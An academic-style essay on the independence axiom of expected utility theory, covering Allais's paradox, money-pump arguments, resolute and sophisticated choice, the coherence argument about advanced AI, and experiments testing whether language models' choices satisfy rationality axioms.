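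Disappointment can explain Allais's choices in the same way. Let the utilities of $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 be 0, 0.9 and 1. Leaving out the common tickets, the safe gamble contributes 0.099 to expected utility and the risky one 0.10, so the agent takes the risk in both problems. Suppose, however, that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain fortune is worse than merely winning nothing, and has a utility of −0.2. The risky gamble in Problem 1 then contributes only 0.098, so an agent who maximizes expected utility chooses the safe gamble in Problem 1 and the risky one in Problem 2, as Allais did.

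The HET Website gives an example in which the consolation prize for missing a trip to Paris is a film set there. Someone who nearly went to Paris may be too disappointed to enjoy the film, while someone who had only hoped for London may enjoy it. The page treats this as a possible failure of independence. But if "the film after missing Paris" counts as a separate outcome, the two people do not share a consolation prize, so step 1 does not apply.

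The problem with this defence is that anyone accused of violating the axiom can answer that the outcomes were not really the same. If the description of every outcome may include the whole lottery, no pattern of choices between lotteries can violate independence.

Gasoline blending could be made to look linear in the same way. In the invented example, C contributes 82 octane points in an even blend with A and 79 in an even blend with B. If "C blended with A" and "C blended with B" count as different ingredients, every blend's octane number becomes a weighted average of its ingredients' contributions. This would not show that octane blends linearly, because the refiner would need a new number for C in every blend.

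Fuller descriptions also create a problem for the theory, which assumes that any outcome can go into any lottery. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" cannot be a certain outcome, because she might have lost the toss. "Nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" makes no sense in a choice where no such fortune was offered. The axiom would require the agent to rank lotteries that could not exist.

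*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects can themselves be among its ends, or only reflect the outcomes those prospects may lead to. If they can be ends, the mother may value the fair toss itself. She then doesn't need to count its fairness as part of each outcome, and can admit that she violates the independence axiom.

Those who want to keep the axiom need a limit on how outcomes can be redescribed. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This would allow distinctions based on fairness, and perhaps disappointment, but exclude those invented to excuse a bad choice. But then we must decide whether the mother's concern for fairness is rational before we can tell whether the axiom forbids her to toss the coin.

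## What the exchange means for coherence arguments about AI

Another defence of the independence axiom appeals to the losses an agent suffers by violating it. Writers on AI risk have used this idea since about 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, has argued similarly. According to this coherence argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. A capable agent, or the people training it, will notice these losses and remove their cause, so sufficiently capable AI systems will end up maximizing expected utility.

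AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of an agent who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The agent will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and less money. A series of trades like this is called a money pump.

The fruit example is an argument only against cyclic preferences, though. The agents in the gasoline example have no cyclic preferences, but they don't maximize expected utility because they violate independence. The coherence argument therefore needs a money pump that works on agents who violate only independence. The 1952 exchange was about how people should choose, and its relevance to AI is inferred from the coherence argument's reliance on the axiom. If chances can be complementary without the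 agent losing anything, a capable AI could continue not to maximize expected utility.

### A money pump for the A, B, C agent

The agent in the gasoline example values A and B equally on their own, but values an even chance of A or C at 87 and an even chance of B or C at 84. It has no reason to pay to swap A for B, so a money pump needs a slightly better version of B. Suppose this version, B+, is worth 91 for certain, interacts with C in the same way B does, and does not interact with A.

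Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it B+ if a fair coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. The ticket is worth 84.5, which is the average of 91 and 80, minus 1 for the interaction. A trader offers to replace B+ with A on the ticket for a fee worth half a point. The new ticket is worth 87, or 86.5 after the fee, so the agent accepts. If the coin then lands heads, the agent has A, worth 90. The trader offers to exchange it for B+, worth 91, for another half point, and the agent accepts again.

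| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent had refused to trade | B+ | C |
| After trading | B+ less two fees | C less one fee |

A defender of the axiom hardly needs the money pump against this agent, because the agent already violates dominance by preferring the ticket with A to the ticket with B+.

The agent that subtracts half the variance from expected utility is a better test because it respects dominance. It prefers Q (an 80% chance of $100) to P (a certain $50), but it prefers a 40% chance of playing P to a 40% chance of playing Q. If it holds the 40% chance of Q, it will pay a small fee to change Q to P. If the 40% event then happens, it will pay to change P back to Q. Neither choice alone picks a dominated lottery, but together they return the agent to the lottery it started with, less the fees.

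The money pump would not work on a refiner. A refiner with a tank of half B+ and half C would also pay to replace the B+ with A, since the octane number would rise from 84.5 to 87. But the tank never turns into pure A, so the refiner never wants B+ back. A lottery does turn into one of its outcomes. Samuelson concluded from this that the outcomes can't interact, whereas in the money pump it gives the trader a second sale.

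### What the pump assumes

The economist Peter Hammond gave the general argument in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). A recent post on the forum LessWrong, *On The Independence Axiom*, reduces it to the premises that the agent carries out the plans it makes and that its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen.

Suppose the agent gets R on tails and chooses between P and Q on heads. After heads, R can no longer happen, so the agent chooses as it would between P and Q alone. Since it carries out its plans, it must also have judged this choice best before the toss. So it ranks "P on heads, R on tails" against "Q on heads, R on tails" exactly as it ranks P against Q, as independence requires. Hammond later derived independence, along with completeness and transitivity, from a condition called prerationality, which concerns avoiding predictably regrettable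 consequences.

The premise about what can still happen is close to Samuelson's idea that R is gone once heads comes up. Allais objected to judging the gamble from after the toss. The money pump partly answers that objection, because the agent has to choose both before and after the toss and can't ignore the later choice.

But an agent can hold that the branch that did not occur still matters. The mother in Machina's example relies on this when she tells her son that he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would pay for a new toss every time the coin picked a child, and neither child would ever get the treat.

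The argument does not need a trader either. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, describes a case with only a chance event and a choice. In a version of the example with this structure, the agent gets C on tails and may choose between A and B+ on heads. It prefers the plan of taking A before the toss, but prefers B+ once the coin has landed heads. Whichever plan it follows, it acts against a preference it has at some point.

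Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they force the agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. That may be enough for a claim about rationality, but the coherence argument about AI is a prediction. For it to hold, such situations would have to come up often enough, and do enough harm, for training or self-correction to remove those preferences.

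### Allais's choices, and a violation that costs nothing

The simple pump works only on an agent who ranks some pair of lotteries one way on their own and the other way in a mixture. Someone who makes Allais's choices may have no such pair, because they may be indifferent between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adapts a case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa to build a pump that works on them too.

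In an example with Savage's prizes, a fair coin decides which gamble the person gets. Heads gives the safe gamble from Allais's second problem (an 11% chance of $500,000), and tails gives the risky gamble from the first (a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing). After heads, the person will pay to switch to the second problem's risky gamble, and after tails, to the first problem's safe one.

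But before the toss, the person has a 50% chance of $500,000, a 5% chance of $2,500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not they will later switch. Someone who foresees the switching will pay a smaller fee in advance to make the trader go away, and so pays for what they could have kept for free. The argument assumes that a lottery gets worse if every prize in it gets worse and the probabilities stay the same. Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts an even stronger principle.

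Some violations of independence are not vulnerable to the simple pump. Gustafsson invented a theory with good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes to show this. In this theory, a lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that is negative. A sure good outcome is better than a sure neutral one, but an even mixture of either with a cancelling outcome has a value of zero. Independence requires the mixture containing the good outcome to be better.

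This agent never reverses a strict preference, so the trader cannot make a second sale. To exclude such cases, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a further dominance principle. In 2020 Gustafsson thought money-pump arguments seemed unable to establish completeness, though *Money-Pump Arguments* later offers an argument for it. The full axiom therefore depends on much more than the threat of being cheated by a trader.

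### Agents that see the trades coming

The agent that loses both fees in the first example is shortsighted. An agent that uses sophisticated choice predicts its own later choices and plans around them. When offered A in place of B+, it foresees that it will pay to get B+ back after heads. Accepting would leave it with B+ less two fees after heads or C less one fee after tails, so it refuses.

The agent can still lose money in another way. Suppose it holds the ticket with A on heads and C on tails, and knows that after heads someone will offer to swap A for B+ at no charge. It would accept, so the ticket is now worth only 84.5 to it instead of 87. The trader offers to lock the ticket for half a point, which would prevent any swap. The locked ticket is worth 86.5 after the fee, so the agent pays. But it could have left the ticket unlocked and kept A, which gives the same prizes with no fee,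 so paying for the lock is dominated. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a pump with this structure, following Hammond, as its main argument for independence.

*On The Independence Axiom* at first claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, and the post now includes a correction. A sophisticated agent might answer that it could not really have kept A, because it knew that it would take B+. People pay for locks and deadlines for the same reason. The disagreement is then about whether a plan is available to an agent who would abandon it.

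Under resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), an agent avoids the problem by carrying out the plan it judged best at the start. It pays nothing for a lock, and after heads it keeps A rather than switching to B+. This does little for the A, B, C agent, which still pays at the start to replace B+ with A and so buys a dominated ticket. The agent who dislikes variance does better, because it pays to turn its 40% chance of Q into a 40% chance of P and later refuses to turn P back into Q. P pays $50 in some cases where Q would have paid nothing, so the lottery this agent gave up does not dominate the result.

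*Money-Pump Arguments* asks what is going on in such an agent when it refuses the last trade.

- The agent may still prefer B+ and keep A anyway. Gustafsson thinks that choosing against one's own preference at the moment of choice is irrational.
- It may have changed its preferences so that it now wants A. But if it had to change them to avoid a loss, the original preferences look faulty. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
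- Making the plan may have removed its ability to take B+. That amounts to having a lock, which was not one of the options in the original problem and which the trader could charge for.
- It may care about sticking to its plan, so that "A, as planned" is better than "B+, against the plan". Gustafsson replies that having once adopted a plan is no reason to follow it after the reasons for adopting it have gone.

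Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, takes a middle position. He argues that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute, because the rationality of each action is assessed locally.

These objections are stronger as claims about rationality than as predictions about machines. A programmer could build a system that computes a plan and then executes it without reconsidering. Gustafsson might call its later choices irrational, but it would not lose the fees, and according to the coherence argument, such losses push an agent towards expected utility. An agent that changes its preferences to keep to a plan fits the prediction better, because it does respond to the prospect of losses. But it gives up its later preference for Q over P and can keep its original ranking of whole plans, which violates independence.

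### The dispute among AI writers

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects to how people in AI safety state the argument. They often claim there are theorems showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley quotes, for example, the claim that "any agent without a consistent utility function is exploitable in some sense", and argues that no such theorems exist.

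The point seems right about independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has no implications for what happens to agents who violate the axioms. One premise of Hammond's result is that only what can still happen matters. The resolute agent who dislikes variance rejects that premise and is a counterexample to the supposed theorem. It ranks every complete plan, never prefers a dominated one, and carries out the plan it ranks highest. So it never follows a dominated strategy in a problem it can plan for from the start, even though it doesn't maximize expected utility.

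A money-pump argument may be good without being a theorem of this kind, but its proponents have to defend its premises. The premise about what can still happen is the hardest to defend.

*On The Independence Axiom* goes further and recommends giving up expected utility as an account of humans and of AI. The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding consistent geometries without it. It cites as evidence a 2022 comment by the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that every known argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about the possible worlds its observations rule out. Updateless decision theory, which AI researchers have developed since 2009, drops that assumption. An updateless agent chooses a single policy that covers every observation it might make, and sticks to it. It could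 therefore plan to take A on heads and then follow through.

An updateless agent does not have to violate independence. It could rank its policies by expected utility, which would satisfy the axiom for policies. One commenter on the post, whose 2009 essay on the independence axiom had helped prompt the theory, recalled that the theory's first write-up still used expected utility, as a placeholder, to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

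The post's other main example drew more criticism. Ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, ranks gambles by how fast they would make wealth grow over time. For bets that multiply wealth, this means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. A commenter pointed out that an expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would make the same choices while satisfying independence. The reply was that the rule changes for bets that add or subtract fixed sums, where the theory implies ignoring risk, so mixing in a different kind of gamble can reverse a ranking. Another critic noted that the post never shows a growth maximizer keeping to a plan that it would drop if it reconsidered. Without such a case, the example gives little support to resolute choice.

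Another objection is that even if advanced AI will maximize some utility function, knowing this may tell us little about how it will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, attributes this objection to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. If utility can depend on the whole history of what an agent does, then an agent that only twitches may be maximizing the utility of twitching. Grace's essay also describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is not a money pump, because the traveller wanted the trip.

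We could likewise say that the A, B, C agent enjoyed trading. But if we can redescribe outcomes this way, as was done to protect the axiom from Allais, then maximizing expected utility rules out no behaviour and predicts none. Grace nonetheless thinks coherence arguments show a real pressure towards pursuing goals. That seems plausible for a system whose choices keep undoing one another, such as the one that goes round in circles buying fruit. It is less clear for a system that violates only independence and keeps to its plans.

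### Tests on language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models value lotteries at their expected utility. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had the models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. They estimated each outcome's utility for a model from how consistently the model chose it over others. They estimated the utilities of lotteries in the same way, then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

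The difference shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for lotteries without stated probabilities. One example is a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the model has to judge for itself which candidate would win. For these lotteries, the difference had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Independence would hold if the difference were zero for every lottery, but a small difference doesn't establish that it holds. An agent that subtracted a hundredth of the variance from expected utility would value lotteries very close to the weighted average and still violate the axiom. A large difference doesn't prove a violation either, because the utilities are inferred from the consistency of choices between outcomes, and a model might maximize the expected value of some other scale. The comparison is evidence that more capable models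 are closer to being linear in probabilities, but it doesn't test independence directly.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the independence axiom by name. They asked models to choose between two lotteries, mixed both with a third, and checked whether the choice stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often with the axioms as a whole than models that did not. But the researchers told the models to maximize their monetary gain, which amounts to telling them to maximize expected value. The sample question is also too easy. It offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise either way. The first option dominates the second, so the agent who dislikes variance would pass the test.

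Other results from the same work are more informative, because the models received no such instruction. When Qwen3-4B, a small model, reasoned about whether to take a simple gamble or a sure sum, its choices fitted a model in which probability weighting and utility for money were both nearly linear. Prompting it to act afraid made the weighting strongly nonlinear, so that even high probabilities of winning received little weight.

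Tak and colleagues also found that when red won the prize, most of the models nearly always chose an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls over one with an unknown mixture. This resembles a well-known violation of the sure-thing principle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The choice alone does not violate the principle, since a model might assign red a lower probability in the unknown urn. To show a violation, the test would also have to offer the same choice with black as the winning colour.

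Some tests of AI models concern axioms other than independence. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found that ten versions of Meta's Llama models generally had transitive preferences, with violations only in versions tuned for chat or instructions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models did worst on the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This condition requires that adding a third option to a menu not change the choice between the first two. Despite its similar name, it does not involve mixing lotteries.

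A more demanding question would leave the goal open and use lotteries where neither option dominates, such as P and Q. A model could choose between a certain $50 and an 80% chance of $100, and then between a 40% chance of $50 and a 32% chance of $100. Taking the certain $50 and then the 32% chance, as people often do in problems like Allais's, would violate independence. So would taking the 80% chance and then the 40% chance, as the agent who dislikes variance would.
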